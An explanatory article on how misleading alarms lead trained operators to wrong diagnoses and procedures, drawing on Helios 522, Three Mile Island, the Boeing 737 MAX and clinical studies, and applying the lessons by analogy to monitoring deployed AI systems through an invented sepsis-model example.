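# Misleading alerts, wrong diagnoses and wrong response procedures in the monitoring of AI systems

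## What is a misleading alert, and what can it make an operator do?

An alert is a signal that calls for a person's attention or action, such as a horn in a cockpit, a flashing tile in a control room or a message on an engineer's phone. A misleading alert leads that person to a fault other than the one that matters most. Even an accurate alert can mislead. If a computer has slowed down and is also producing dangerous results, a warning about its speed may lead everyone to work on the speed instead of the results.

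An operator is the person who watches a system and must respond when it fails, such as a pilot, a control-room operator or a software engineer on call. Operators usually follow response procedures, the written steps for handling a fault, which pilots call checklists and software teams call runbooks. Most procedures suit one kind of fault, so an operator who misdiagnoses the fault will usually choose the wrong procedure too. Accidents of this kind have a long history in aviation and nuclear power. Teams that run AI systems now work in much the same way, but researchers have done most of the experiments on pilots, reactor crews and medical staff, so the findings apply to AI monitoring largely by analogy.

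Older industries, which mostly say "alarm" where software teams say "alert", have long complained about two other problems. A false alarm sounds when the condition it reports is absent. A nuisance alarm is technically correct but needs no action. Both do harm by leading operators to ignore later alarms, whereas a misleading alert does harm when the operator takes it seriously.

### From alert to action

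An alert takes effect in four steps: the operator notices it, diagnoses the fault, chooses a procedure and carries it out. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) uses three steps for process plants (detect, diagnose, respond) and counts the choice of remedy as part of diagnosis. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviewed thousands of papers and technical reports on human performance and identified noticing, understanding, decision-making and action, plus teamwork, since reactors have crews. The closest counterpart for AI is in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), where human overseers monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene.

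The NRC stresses that people return to earlier steps and do several things at once rather than working through the steps in order. Someone halfway through a procedure, for example, is still noticing things. Separating the steps is useful because it lets us identify the one where an error occurred.

The NRC sorts errors in the last step, carrying out the response, into slips, where the action does not go as planned, and lapses, where the operator forgets a step or does it at the wrong time. These errors seem to be the smaller part of the problem. According to AIChE, most failures to deal with an alarm begin in detection or diagnosis, and it is much less common for an operator to know what to do but turn the wrong valve. AIChE gives no figures, and its experience is with process plants, so the proportion may well differ for AI services.

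An operator who misdiagnoses a fault can cause damage by correctly carrying out the wrong procedure. Steps meant for one fault may only waste time when the fault is a different one, or they may remove whatever was keeping the real fault in check. The latter happened in March 1979 at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a relief valve had stuck open and coolant was escaping through it. The operators were watching the water level in the pressurizer, the tank that controls the pressure of the cooling water. The level was high and rising, which made it look as if there was too much water. Plant procedures set a limit on the level, and the operators had learned in the Navy to dread an overfilled system. Within five minutes they had cut the emergency water supply almost to nothing, and it stayed there for hours. This would have protected an overfilled reactor, but the reactor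 was leaking. The NRC's *Representations of Selected Operational Events from an ATHEANA Perspective*, a set of accident analyses, identifies the action as a substantial cause of the damage to the core (ATHEANA is a method for studying human error in nuclear plants).

Carrying out the response carefully does not reveal the mistake. The NRC's scheme includes checking the result as part of the action step, but an operator who has cut the flow of water and then checks the flow will find it cut. The risk is greatest with event-based procedures, which require the operator to identify the fault first; symptom-based procedures start from measured conditions instead.

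Safety engineers in the process industries usually assume that an operator will respond properly to an alarm nine times in ten. AIChE applies that figure only to simple actions with good written instructions, and only when the operator can tell from clear, reliable signs that the plant needs them. When an alert is misleading, the operator no longer has those clear signs, even though the action is as simple as before.

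### Five ways an alert can mislead

Several of these can be at work in one accident, and at Three Mile Island several were.

- One signal has two meanings. On Helios Airways flight 522 in 2005, the same horn served for a wrong take-off setting and for a failure of cabin pressure.
- The alert is true but reports a side effect of the main failure. At Three Mile Island the loss of coolant left a mixture of steam and water in the pipes, which made the coolant pumps vibrate. The operators responded to the vibration by shutting the pumps down, the first of them about 74 minutes into the accident and the rest 27 minutes later, by the NRC's timeline.
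- The alert is true but reports an unrelated minor fault. An engineer learns that a disk is filling up, say, in the same hour that corrupted data begin to reach the model on that machine.
- A sensor or indicator reports wrongly. The panel light for the stuck valve at Three Mile Island showed the position that the controls had commanded, and the valve was somewhere else.
- Another event masks the real failure, hiding its signs or explaining them away. The pipe beyond that valve was hot, as it would be with coolant pouring through, but the valve had a history of leaking and the operators discounted the heat.

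Masking and a wrong indicator both contributed to an incident at Crystal River 3, a Florida reactor, in December 1991. A spray valve that lowers the pressure of the cooling water failed partly open while its light showed it closed. By the NRC's account, the briefing at the start of the shift had mentioned a problem with that indicator. The crew attributed the falling pressure to the water shrinking as it cooled, which is an ordinary event, and raised the reactor's power to warm it. This was a suitable response to cooling, but it did nothing about the open valve. The crew then blocked the automatic safety systems for six minutes. The trouble ended when a supervisor suggested closing another valve on the same line.

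Only a wrong indicator is a defect in the monitoring equipment. Alerts for side effects and unrelated minor faults are accurate, so engineers cannot remove the problem just by making each alarm more reliable. What counts as a side effect also depends on which part of the system the operator is responsible for. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter from the company's guidance on running large services, gives the example of a slow database, which is a symptom for the database team to explain but the cause of the problem for the team whose website has slowed down.

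### What a dashboard for an AI system shows

A dashboard is a screen that summarises a service's main measurements. For ordinary web services, Google recommends four: response time, traffic, errors and how close the system is to full capacity. Teams that run AI systems add others to these, including some for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps using software tools.

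| Measure | What it records | Bearing on whether outputs are correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Response time | How long an answer takes | None |
| Error rate | Share of requests that fail | Very little, since a wrong answer usually counts as a success |
| Input drift | How far incoming data have moved from earlier data | Indirect: a reason to suspect the outputs |
| Quality scores | Grades that a program or a second AI model gives to outputs | An estimate, as good as the grader |
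| Safety-filter flags | Outputs that a filter classes as unsafe | Covers unsafe content, not ordinary mistakes |
| Records of agents' actions | The steps, tools and data behind an output | None until someone examines them |

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes the same distinction between whether a system still works as intended and whether its infrastructure provides consistent service. A system can provide consistent service even when it no longer works as intended. Participants in the workshops behind the report found it "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how", and one did not know what the plan was after an anomaly turned up.

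Commercial dashboards mix the two kinds of measure. Microsoft's *Monitor and analyze AI Agent usage and performance* describes a dashboard that shows response times and error rates beside scores, based on a sample of interactions, for how well an agent understood a request, chose its tools and kept to its task. In another Microsoft guide, the quality score appears only if the team has switched on continuous evaluation. Without it, a team may see charts of speed, failures and usage but nothing about quality.

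The error rate is the measure most likely to give operators false reassurance, because it can miss errors that its name implies it counts. A web server can return its standard success code with the wrong content, and Google notes that only an end-to-end test will catch this.

Input drift is a reason to check a model's outputs, but it does not measure harm. In mid-2023, Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, detected a shift in one blood test used as an input to a model that predicts hospital admissions. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) traces the shift to a new laboratory test kit introduced that March. The alert was correct, but the effect on patients' risk scores was small. In a simulation of the following 18 months, the scores of nearly 10% of patients moved by more than 0.1 percentage points, and those of about 1% moved by more than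 one percentage point. A shift in a more influential input could have had a larger effect. Outputs can also get worse without input drift. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) distinguishes a change in the inputs from concept drift, in which the inputs look the same but their relation to the right answer has changed.

Quality scores are not a direct measure of correctness, because they miss the errors that the grader misses. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) describes how an AI judge's scores for clinical notes might hold steady while clinicians who audit the same system find a growing number of notes without follow-up instructions. To measure correctness, a team has to compare outputs with something outside the system, such as an expert's reading of the case or what later happened to the patient,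 both of which take a long time to obtain.

Detailed records make that comparison possible. Noori and colleagues propose a log with an entry for every use of a medical model, including its inputs, outputs, intermediate steps and, where available, the patient's outcome. They tried it on a model that warns of organ failure in a Swiss intensive-care unit. Even among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours, the predicted risk fell from 0.18 when the latest laboratory result was under 2 hours old to 0.01 when it was over 22 hours old. The model was partly using a recent test as a stand-in for clinicians' concern. A doctor could easily mistake the falling score for a sign of recovery. This is a silent failure, which means it produces wrong results without triggering an alert. A chart of response times or failed requests would not have revealed it.

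### An invented example: the sepsis model

In this invented example, a hospital uses a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every hour the model calculates a risk score for each patient from their pulse, temperature and laboratory results, and a nurse goes to the bedside of any patient with a high score. One of the laboratory results is lactate, which tends to rise in the blood of patients with severe sepsis. On Monday morning the laboratory switches from reporting lactate in milligrams per decilitre to millimoles per litre. A very sick patient's lactate level, which would have been reported as 36, is now reported as 4. The software still treats the number as milligrams per decilitre, and 4 would be low and harmless in that unit, so the patient's risk score drops.

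That same morning a backup job is using up the servers' capacity, and answers that normally take one second take nine. The engineer on call gets a "slow response" alert.

The hospital has two runbooks that might apply. One is for slow responses, where staff restart the servers. The other is for suspect outputs, where staff withdraw the model and screen patients for sepsis by hand. The engineer sees the alert at once, concludes that the servers are overloaded and correctly follows the runbook for slow responses. The restart stops the backup job, response time returns to one second and the alert clears, but patients with dangerous lactate levels still get low scores.

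The servers really were overloaded, so the diagnosis was right in a narrow sense, and the cleared alert seems to confirm it. Little else on the dashboard would have shown the engineer the mistake. The error rate stays flat because 4 is a valid number, and the safety filter has nothing to flag. A drift chart for lactate, if the hospital keeps one, should show a ninefold fall within hours, far sooner than the subtle change at Clalit was discovered, but an engineer responding to an alert about slow servers has no particular reason to open it.

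The runbooks also differ a good deal in how disruptive they are. A restart takes minutes and the engineer can do it alone. Withdrawing the model takes nurses away from other work, removes a safeguard if the model turns out to be sound, and probably needs someone else's consent. In the radiology example that Gaube and colleagues work through, a clinical lead suspends the AI tool, and safety officers follow its errors on a dashboard. The engineer in the invented hospital could show a clinical lead only a chart of slow response times that had by then returned to normal.

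## How have misleading alarms led trained crews to the wrong procedure?

Accident investigators have reconstructed several cases in which a trained crew took an alarm seriously but dealt with the wrong fault. Three of the best documented, none of which involved an AI system, are the loss of Helios Airways flight 522 in 2005, the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019.

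### Helios Airways flight 522

Helios 522, a Boeing 737-300 with 121 people on board, left Larnaca for Athens and Prague on the morning of 14 August 2005. During the night, an engineer had switched the pressurization system from automatic to manual to test the cabin for leaks. *Aircraft Accident Report Helios Airways Flight HCY522* (2006), by Greece's air accident board (AAIASB), concludes that the switch was still set to manual at takeoff. The test instructions ended with a step to return the aircraft to its initial condition, but the items listed under that step did not include this switch. The pilots then missed the switch's position in three separate checks. With the system in manual, the valve that lets air out of the cabin stayed partly open, and the cabin air thinned as the aircraft climbed.

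The 737 used the same intermittent horn for two faults. On the ground, it meant that the flaps or another control had the wrong setting for take-off. In the air, it meant that the "cabin altitude" had passed 10,000 feet, meaning the air in the cabin had become as thin as the air outside at that height.

| Time (UTC) | Aircraft altitude | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 06:07:13 | Ground | Take-off |
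| 06:12:38 | 12,040 ft | The horn sounds |
| 06:14:11 | 15,966 ft | The captain radios the airline's operations centre |
| About 06:14 | About 18,000 ft | Oxygen masks drop in the passenger cabin |
| 06:20:21 | 28,900 ft | Last radio transmission by the pilots |
| 06:23:32 | 34,000 ft | The aircraft levels off on autopilot |
| 08:49:50 | 34,000 ft | The left engine runs out of fuel |
| 09:03:32 | Ground | The aircraft hits a hillside north-west of Athens airport |

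Within half a minute of the horn sounding, the pilots had disconnected the autopilot, pulled back the throttles and then re-engaged the automatic controls. Pulling back the throttles is the right response to a take-off warning, because a pilot who hears one on the runway has to abandon the take-off. For a cabin altitude warning, the airline's procedures required the pilots to put on their oxygen masks at once. They should also have stopped the climb, but they did neither. According to the airline's dispatcher, the captain reported "Take-off configuration warning on" and a fault in the equipment cooling fans, which keep the electronics from overheating.

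The cooling fault was a second misleading alert, caused by the first problem. The fan sensors respond to airflow, and the air had become too thin for them to work properly. At about 17,000 feet the Master Caution came on, a general light that directs pilots to a more specific one on the overhead panel. Either the cooling lights or the passenger oxygen mask light could have triggered it. The pilots took 53 seconds to cancel it, and until then a second fault could not set it off again. The investigators think the pilots found the cooling lights and looked no further. A cooling fault would also have been easy to believe, because the aircraft's log had nine entries about that system from the previous two months.

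The captain then spoke to the ground engineer who had done the leak test. The engineer told police five days later that he had asked the captain to confirm that the pressurization panel was set to automatic. The captain replied by asking where the circuit breakers for the cooling equipment were. They were behind his seat, and he may have got up to reach them. By this time both pilots were probably suffering from hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs thinking before it causes unconsciousness. The horn was still sounding. The button to silence it was part of the pressurization controls, so the pilots would have needed the right diagnosis to think of pressing it.

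Parts of this account rest on memory, because nobody recorded the conversation with the operations centre and the cockpit recorder kept only the last 30 minutes of the flight. AAIASB considered whether the captain, a German speaking English under stress, had understood the horn and merely called it by its more familiar name. It thought this unlikely because of what he did with the throttles, and that seems right. Hypoxia makes the later errors harder to interpret, but it can hardly explain the first reaction, which came when the cabin altitude had only just reached 10,000 feet.

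### The same horn before and after

Other crews had already made this mistake. In February 2001 the pilots of a 737 in Norway took the horn for a false take-off warning and pulled its circuit breaker to silence it. They put on their masks only when a light showed that the passengers' masks had dropped. In September 2002 an Irish crew searched for a configuration fault and tried moving the throttles before the captain noticed that the air-conditioning packs, which feed air to the cabin, were off. The investigators found ten reports in which crews admitted confusing the two warnings, at least briefly. These came from NASA's collection of voluntary pilot reports and a second set compiled by the industry. One pilot blamed the routine of testing the horn before departure, which teaches crews to associate the sound only with take-off.

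Norwegian investigators recommended that the airline, the regulator and Boeing reconsider the dual use of the horn. Boeing told the airline in December 2002 that the horn had not changed since 1967 and that it was considering an optional message system, which was at least two or three years away. Irish investigators asked for a warning light, and Boeing answered in June 2003 that it had no plans to offer one. But from 2003 the first step in its checklist for a cabin altitude warning was to put on oxygen masks, and in May 2005 it approved a new training manual section on telling the two warnings apart, which was due out in October 2005, two months after the crash.

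Pilots who believe they are hearing a take-off warning have no reason to open a checklist that begins with oxygen masks. In June 2006 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tried to address this problem with a procedure that pilots could start without first working out which fault they had. If an intermittent horn sounded in flight, they were to put on their masks and then go to the cabin altitude checklist.

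Crews continued to misread the horn after the 2006 change. EASA's *Boeing 737 Cabin Altitude Warning Confusion* (2009), a bulletin from the European regulator, describes several more incidents, including one in which the crew first mistook the horn for a mobile phone. In some of these incidents, the equipment-cooling light came on and delayed the crew further, as it had on Helios 522.

The FAA then ordered separate warning lights for cabin altitude and take-off configuration. Its *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Model 737-100, -200, -200C, -300, -400* (2011) gave airlines 36 months to fit them, at an estimated $4,438 an aircraft for parts and labour. Continental Airlines asked for 60 months and the FAA refused. *Airworthiness Directives; the Boeing Company* (2013) extended the requirement to newer 737s, again with 36 months to comply, so some aircraft would have flown without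 the lights for more than a decade after Helios 522. In its summary of the accident, *Boeing 737-300*, the FAA accepts that the crash called into question the assumptions on which it had allowed one horn to serve for both warnings.

The warning system itself has also had faults. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2012) followed a report from a crew who had lost cabin pressure and heard no horn. The new lights were added to stop a misleading alarm, but FAA's *Erroneous Illumination of Cabin Altitude Warning Lights in High Altitude Landing Mode* (2025) lists 32 aircraft in which a mistake in Boeing's wiring instructions could make them come on too early on flights to high airports. The FAA did not consider this unsafe.

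An incident in October 2023 shows how much depends on the order in which a crew does things. The crew of a passenger 737 climbing out of Manchester got a pressurization warning and correctly saw that the engine bleeds, which supply the cabin with air, were off. They switched the bleeds on and kept climbing without oxygen masks, according to the UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *B738 (G-TAWD), en-route north of Lincolnshire UK, 17 October 2023* (2024). This put them at risk of losing consciousness if their diagnosis was wrong or incomplete. It was not quite complete, since a fault in an air-conditioning pack then appeared. The crew turned back, and the flight ended safely.

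On 17 May 2025 the two pilots of a cargo 737, registered G-NPTA, heard the cabin altitude warning shortly before they were due to begin their descent to Edinburgh. They put on their masks and made an emergency descent. After levelling off, the captain looked at the overhead panel and found both air-conditioning packs switched off. The packs needed an unusual setting because the cargo included dry ice, and the captain thought one of the pilots might have switched them off while trying to correct what looked like a mistake, though neither remembered doing so. AAIB's *Boeing 737-86N, G-NPTA* (2025) relies on the captain's report, and the pilots may well have understood the warning from the start, so the case does not prove that the drill protects a crew that has made a wrong diagnosis. But masks and a descent would have protected them whatever the cause, and they could then look for it in breathable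 air.

### Three Mile Island

An ambiguous sound misled the Helios pilots. The operators at Three Mile Island had several instruments that seemed to agree, and the one they trusted most was accurate.

The accident began at about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, when the pumps that supply water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor's cooling water heated up and its pressure rose. A relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened, as it should have, and the reactor shut down. A few seconds later, the pressure had fallen enough for the valve to close, and the controls cut the power holding it open. The light on the panel indicated only whether the valve had power, so it went out even though the valve had stuck open.

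The water level then misled the operators. In a reactor of this type, the cooling water is kept under enough pressure to stop it boiling, and normally only the pressurizer contains steam. The operators had no instrument that showed how much water covered the reactor's core, so they judged it from the level in the pressurizer. They reasoned that if there was water in the highest tank, the pipes and vessel below must be full. This works for most leaks, because the level falls as water escapes. But here the hole was at the top of the pressurizer. As the pressure dropped, water elsewhere in the system began to boil, and the steam pushed the remaining water up into the pressurizer and towards the open valve, so the level rose while the reactor was losing water.

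The high level made it look as if the system was overfilled, a condition the operators had learned to fear and called "going solid". Without a cushion of steam in the pressurizer, a small change can raise the pressure sharply and damage the pipes. So when emergency pumps started automatically about two minutes into the accident, the operators cut back the flow to keep the level within its limit, and they also drained some water. They needed the procedure for a loss of coolant, which was to leave the emergency pumps running and close the block valve, a second valve on the same line as the one that had stuck. Somebody closed the block valve about two hours and twenty minutes after the accident began, when the core was already becoming uncovered.

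Some of the evidence suggested that the system was not overfilled, because pressure was falling while the level rose. The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, noted in *The Need for Change* (1979) that under a plant procedure, a temperature above 200°F in the pipe beyond the relief valve was a sign that the valve was open. The operators had a reading higher than that, but they attributed it to the old leak.

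As with the Helios horn, a similar incident had preceded the accident at Three Mile Island. In September 1977 the relief valve at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant of similar design, stuck open in the same way, and the operators also cut back the emergency water when the pressurizer level rose. The core was not damaged, because they found the open valve after about 20 minutes and the reactor had been running at only 9% of full power. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the company that supplied both reactors, warned colleagues in writing that the same response at higher power could uncover the core. The operators at Three Mile Island had received no new instructions about this when their valve stuck open.

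### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX crashes each began with a faulty reading from one angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. The MAX had one sensor on each side of the nose and new software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when the angle seemed too large by moving the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail. MCAS worked only in manual flight with the flaps retracted, and a high reading from one sensor was enough to activate it. If a pilot used the electric trim switches to bring the nose back up and the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

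A false high reading therefore made the captain's control column shake, which is the standard warning of a stall. It also triggered two alerts, IAS DISAGREE and ALT DISAGREE, which indicated that the airspeed and altitude on the captain's side did not match those on the first officer's. Once the flaps were up, the false reading also caused the aircraft to push its own nose down.

The warnings indicated a stall or unreliable airspeed, each of which has its own procedure. The danger was the stabilizer, which requires the Runaway Stabilizer procedure. In that procedure, the crew holds the column firmly, disconnects the autopilot and automatic throttle, moves two cutout switches to stop the electric trim, and trims the aircraft by hand with a wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) compares three flights on which the warnings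 were misleading in this way. It draws on the preliminary accident reports, so some details may have changed since.

| | Lion Air, the flight before the accident | Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left sensor's excess over the right | About 20° | About 20° | About 59° |
| First automatic nose-down movement | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 9 seconds |
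| Use of cutout switches | Off, on again, then off for the rest of the flight | No sign of it in the data the NTSB describes | Off, then apparently on again shortly before impact |
| Outcome | Landed safely | All 189 on board died | All 157 on board died |

The first two flights are the closest comparison because they used the same aircraft with the same fault. The crew of the earlier flight countered the nose-down movements several times before noticing that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain isolated the fault by switching off the electric trim, switching it back on, seeing the problem return almost immediately and switching it off again. The crew carried out three checklists. Airspeed Unreliable and ALT DISAGREE dealt with side effects of the bad sensor, and the third was Runaway Stabilizer.

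According to the NTSB, the captain told an engineer after landing about the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light for the system that controls how heavy the column feels. All of these were side effects. A crew can pass misleading alerts on to the next team in this way, even after finding a response that works.

The next crew, on flight 610, asked air traffic control for their altitude and later their speed, evidently to work out which instruments to believe. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS inactive, and then retracted them. MCAS moved the nose down more than 20 times in the next six minutes. The pilots countered all but the last few of these movements, which kept the aircraft flying but did not stop MCAS from activating again. They countered the last few only in part.

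The crew of Ethiopian 302 found the right procedure but could not, or did not, complete it. In November 2018, after the first crash, the FAA had issued an emergency directive that described the effects of a bad sensor and told pilots to use the runaway stabilizer procedure and leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian crew discussed the switches and used them early on, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, and they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The column shook the whole time. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder shows two brief nose-up commands from the electric trim, which could have worked only if the switches were back on. MCAS then activated once more.

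### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake, so it tested pilots' responses in an engineering simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and saw the nose drop. But Boeing did not simulate a cause for the movement, so the column did not shake and the pilots got none of the disagreement alerts. Boeing told the NTSB that it had wanted to test how pilots responded to the movement, whatever its cause.

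That was much easier to diagnose than what the three crews faced, because only one thing was going wrong. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement, act immediately to relieve the force on the column and follow the procedure they had memorised. It therefore rated the hazard "major", a category that allows for extra workload and reduced control and sits below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The rating determined how much protection the design needed, and a function rated catastrophic could hardly have depended on one sensor.

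Boeing used these assumptions for the flight controls of all its models, not only the MAX. They were consistent with FAA guidance, which let manufacturers assume that a pilot would act at once. The weakness was already known. In 1996 an FAA team wrote that in some aircraft the secondary warnings that accompany a major failure made it hard for crews to tell what had failed first. In 2002 a joint study by the FAA and the industry found that there was no method for estimating how likely human error was with a particular design.

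The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once could affect pilots' responses. It also saw a resemblance to Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. French investigators had found that a succession of failure messages did not help that crew to identify the cause, blocked airspeed probes, or to connect the messages with a procedure. In a letter of 26 September 2019 the NTSB (2019) sent the FAA seven recommendations and asked for a reply within 90 days:

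1. Make Boeing redo the MAX safety assessments that relied on an immediate and correct response from pilots, taking account of every alert that could appear, and change the design, procedures or training where necessary.
2. Require the same for all other large aircraft certified in the US.
3. Tell foreign regulators about the second recommendation so that they can consider it too.
4. Develop sound methods for testing assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to failures.
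5. Write those methods into the certification rules, and re-examine the assumptions the existing guidance allows.
6. Develop design standards for diagnostic tools that show pilots more clearly what has failed and what to do first.
7. Require such tools in large aircraft.

The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had rewritten the software so that MCAS compares both sensors and activates only once for each high reading. Boeing also revised the checklists, and pilots had to train for the failure in a simulator. The new software prevents a single bad sensor from causing the nose-down push, but a bad sensor can still make the control column shake and set off the disagreement messages.

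The broader recommendations seem to have moved more slowly. Part of the pressure came from Congress, which passed a law in December 2020 that barred the FAA, after two years, from certifying a new large aircraft unless its alerting system helped the crew decide which problem to deal with first. In December 2022 Congress exempted the remaining MAX models, on condition that Boeing add a further source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence a false stall warning. In August 2024 the FAA issued a new rule on system safety assessments, but it mainly covers hidden faults that become dangerous in combination with a second failure. Most of the NTSB's recommendations concern how pilots respond to several alerts at once.

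An incident rehearsal for an AI service can closely resemble Boeing's simulator test. If the team breaks one component and tells the on-call engineer to expect a fault there, the rehearsal tests whether the engineer can carry out the runbook, but not whether they would have chosen it with five other alerts on the screen.

### Selection and hindsight

Three accidents are too few to show how common this kind of error is. Dunn and colleagues (2015) add a few more cases in their review of 11 vessel overflows in process plants. AIChE cites that review when it places most failures in detection and diagnosis, and it says nuisance alarms, floods of alarms, poor displays and too little training set operators up to fail. Without a count for each stage, "most" could mean anywhere from six to ten of the 11 cases.

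The review also covers only vessels that overflowed. An operator who turns the wrong valve may see within a minute that the level has not changed and turn the right one, preventing an overflow. An operator with the wrong diagnosis has no such prompt. Diagnostic errors may therefore make up a larger share of accidents than of all errors. Their share of accidents is still a good reason to worry about them, but it does not show how often operators make them compared with other errors.

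Accident reports have the same bias, because nobody investigates the many occasions on which a crew believed the first alarm and was right. Some figures do exist for the Helios horn. Boeing's review of 737 pressurization incidents from 1998 to 2004 found 74 in which the horn sounded, and in 29 of them the passengers' oxygen masks also dropped, according to AAIASB. In the other 45, the crew presumably dealt with the problem before the cabin altitude reached 14,000 feet, where the masks deploy, so most crews who heard the horn did well enough. That fits with the ten admitted confusions in the pilots' reports, although reporting is voluntary, the two collections cover different periods, and a crew who recovered quickly may not have thought the confusion worth reporting.

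Knowing the outcome also changes how the evidence looks. AAIASB remarked that, with hindsight, it seemed irrational to mistake the horn for a warning that could sound only on the ground, then explained over several pages why two experienced pilots might do it. Readers of the Three Mile Island story know from the start that the valve is open, so every hot pipe and falling reading looks like a clue. The operators had those readings among more than a hundred alarms in the first few minutes, with nothing to show which were important. When people keep to a diagnosis after contrary evidence becomes available, psychologists call it a fixation error, but an investigator can easily overestimate how available the evidence was.

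The near misses partly remedy this, because they show people making the same errors before anyone knew how they could end. The Norwegian and Irish crews misread the same horn as the Helios pilots, and the operators at Davis-Besse cut back the same emergency water. Because different people at different companies repeated these errors, it is hard to blame the accidents on one careless crew. The Helios investigators also found criticisms of the first officer's use of checklists in his training records, and gave them considerable weight. Both explanations can be true, because a design that most crews cope with will still tend to mislead those who are tired, distracted or weaker at checklists. An airline cannot ensure that such a crew is never flying when the switch is in the wrong position.

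## Why do people follow the first alarm and stay with it?

Operators are usually right to attend to the loudest signal and to suspect a fault they have seen before. These habits fail when the loudest signal is about a minor fault. An operator who has settled on a diagnosis may then keep it for a long time. Most of the evidence comes from doctors, medical students and reactor crews.

### How the first explanation takes hold

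An alarm works by capturing attention. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994), a review of research on accidents, points out that a person can attend to only one thing at a time, so a signal that captures attention also draws it away from something else. The most noticeable signal may not be the most important. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes an experiment in which novice pathologists tended to look at eye-catching but irrelevant parts of an image, and returned to them nearly three times as often as experts did. Experience evidently helps people ignore irrelevant parts of an image, but it may help less with a horn or a flashing message, which designers make conspicuous on purpose.

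After noticing the signal, an operator has to think of a cause, and familiar causes come to mind first. People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall examples of it, which psychologists call availability. *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* notes that this habit usually helps, but that doctors who had recently dealt with one disease have mistaken a similar-looking case for it. The Helios aircraft had recently had cooling faults, and the relief valve at Three Mile Island had a history of leaking. In the invented hospital, an engineer who has restarted overloaded servers a dozen times will think of overload within seconds, usually correctly.

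People then interpret later evidence through the explanation they already have. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* (2026) distinguishes two ways this can happen. In anchoring, people start from an early piece of information and adjust too little away from it. In confirmation bias, they search for supporting evidence or give it more weight. *The Dynamics of Diagnosing* (Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll, 2008) models the process as a loop. The more plausible a diagnosis seems, the less weight the doctor gives to new cues, so contrary cues do less to weaken the diagnosis and it comes to seem more plausible still.

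Woods and colleagues describe an incident during heart surgery that began with a misleading alarm. The team was using an electronic controller to give a drug that lowers blood pressure. Its alarm sounded because no drug was flowing, and the operator found a closed valve in the tubing and opened it. But the device had been assembled in a way that let the drug flow freely. The controller measured the flow by counting drops, and a continuous stream has no drops, so the alarm sounded again with the same message. The patient's blood pressure was falling, and the operator switched the controller off. This cut the power, but the drug kept flowing. When the doctors looked for the cause of the low pressure, they saw that the controller was off and ruled it out. They noticed that the first drug's bag was nearly empty only when hanging another drug beside it. The patient suffered no lasting harm because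 the doctors had treated the low pressure with suitable drugs before they knew its cause.

Operators can also attribute the symptoms of one fault to another, especially if they know that the other fault causes a symptom but not how strongly. *The Cognitive Environment Simulation as a Tool for Modeling Human Performance* (Woods, Pople and Roth, 1990) reports simulator tests of a ruptured tube in a steam generator, a fault that lets reactor coolant escape into the separate steam circuit. In the textbook version, a radiation alarm lets crews diagnose the fault in about a minute. When a brief power cut disabled that alarm, six experienced crews took between 4.5 and 20 minutes. Three crews of training instructors then faced a version with an extra leak, at the seals of the coolant pumps, which accounted for part of the fall in water level. They did not suspect the tube until 13 to 18 minutes after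 the reactor shut down. Three crews are too few, and too different from the other six, to show how much of the delay came from the extra leak.

The same project built a computer program to diagnose these faults. Its rules included a limit on how fast a seal leak could lower the water level. The level was falling faster than that, so the program kept searching and found the ruptured tube too. An operator who knows that seal leaks lower the level, but not how fast, has no reason to look for a second fault.

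People can also look at contrary evidence without changing their minds. In *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses*, Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2024) tracked the eyes of 19 residents, doctors in specialist training, as each diagnosed 12 written cases. Each case included a suggested diagnosis, supposedly from a colleague, and half the suggestions were wrong. A wrong suggestion cut accuracy from 57% to 20%. Residents who received a wrong suggestion and got the case wrong spent 3.9 seconds on the details that pointed to the right answer, about as long as residents who had been given the right answer. Those who overcame the wrong suggestion spent 6.3 seconds on those details. The longer look may have caused the change of mind or followed from it. Residents' confidence averaged between 64% and 67% whether they were right or wrong.

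A heavy workload makes it harder for people to reconsider their first explanation. In the heart surgery incident, the falling blood pressure was an immediate threat, and Woods and colleagues think that in a calmer situation the team might have asked whether "off" meant that the drug had stopped. *How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning?* reports an experiment in which 25 physicians watched recorded consultations with added complications, such as a language barrier, an upset patient or a wrong suggested diagnosis. The physicians were more likely to miss important information when two complications were present. People can also focus too narrowly on a single detail. *Cognitive biases in nursing students' clinical decision-making* describes a student in a simulation who kept questioning the choice of intravenous fluid while the patient's blood pressure worsened.

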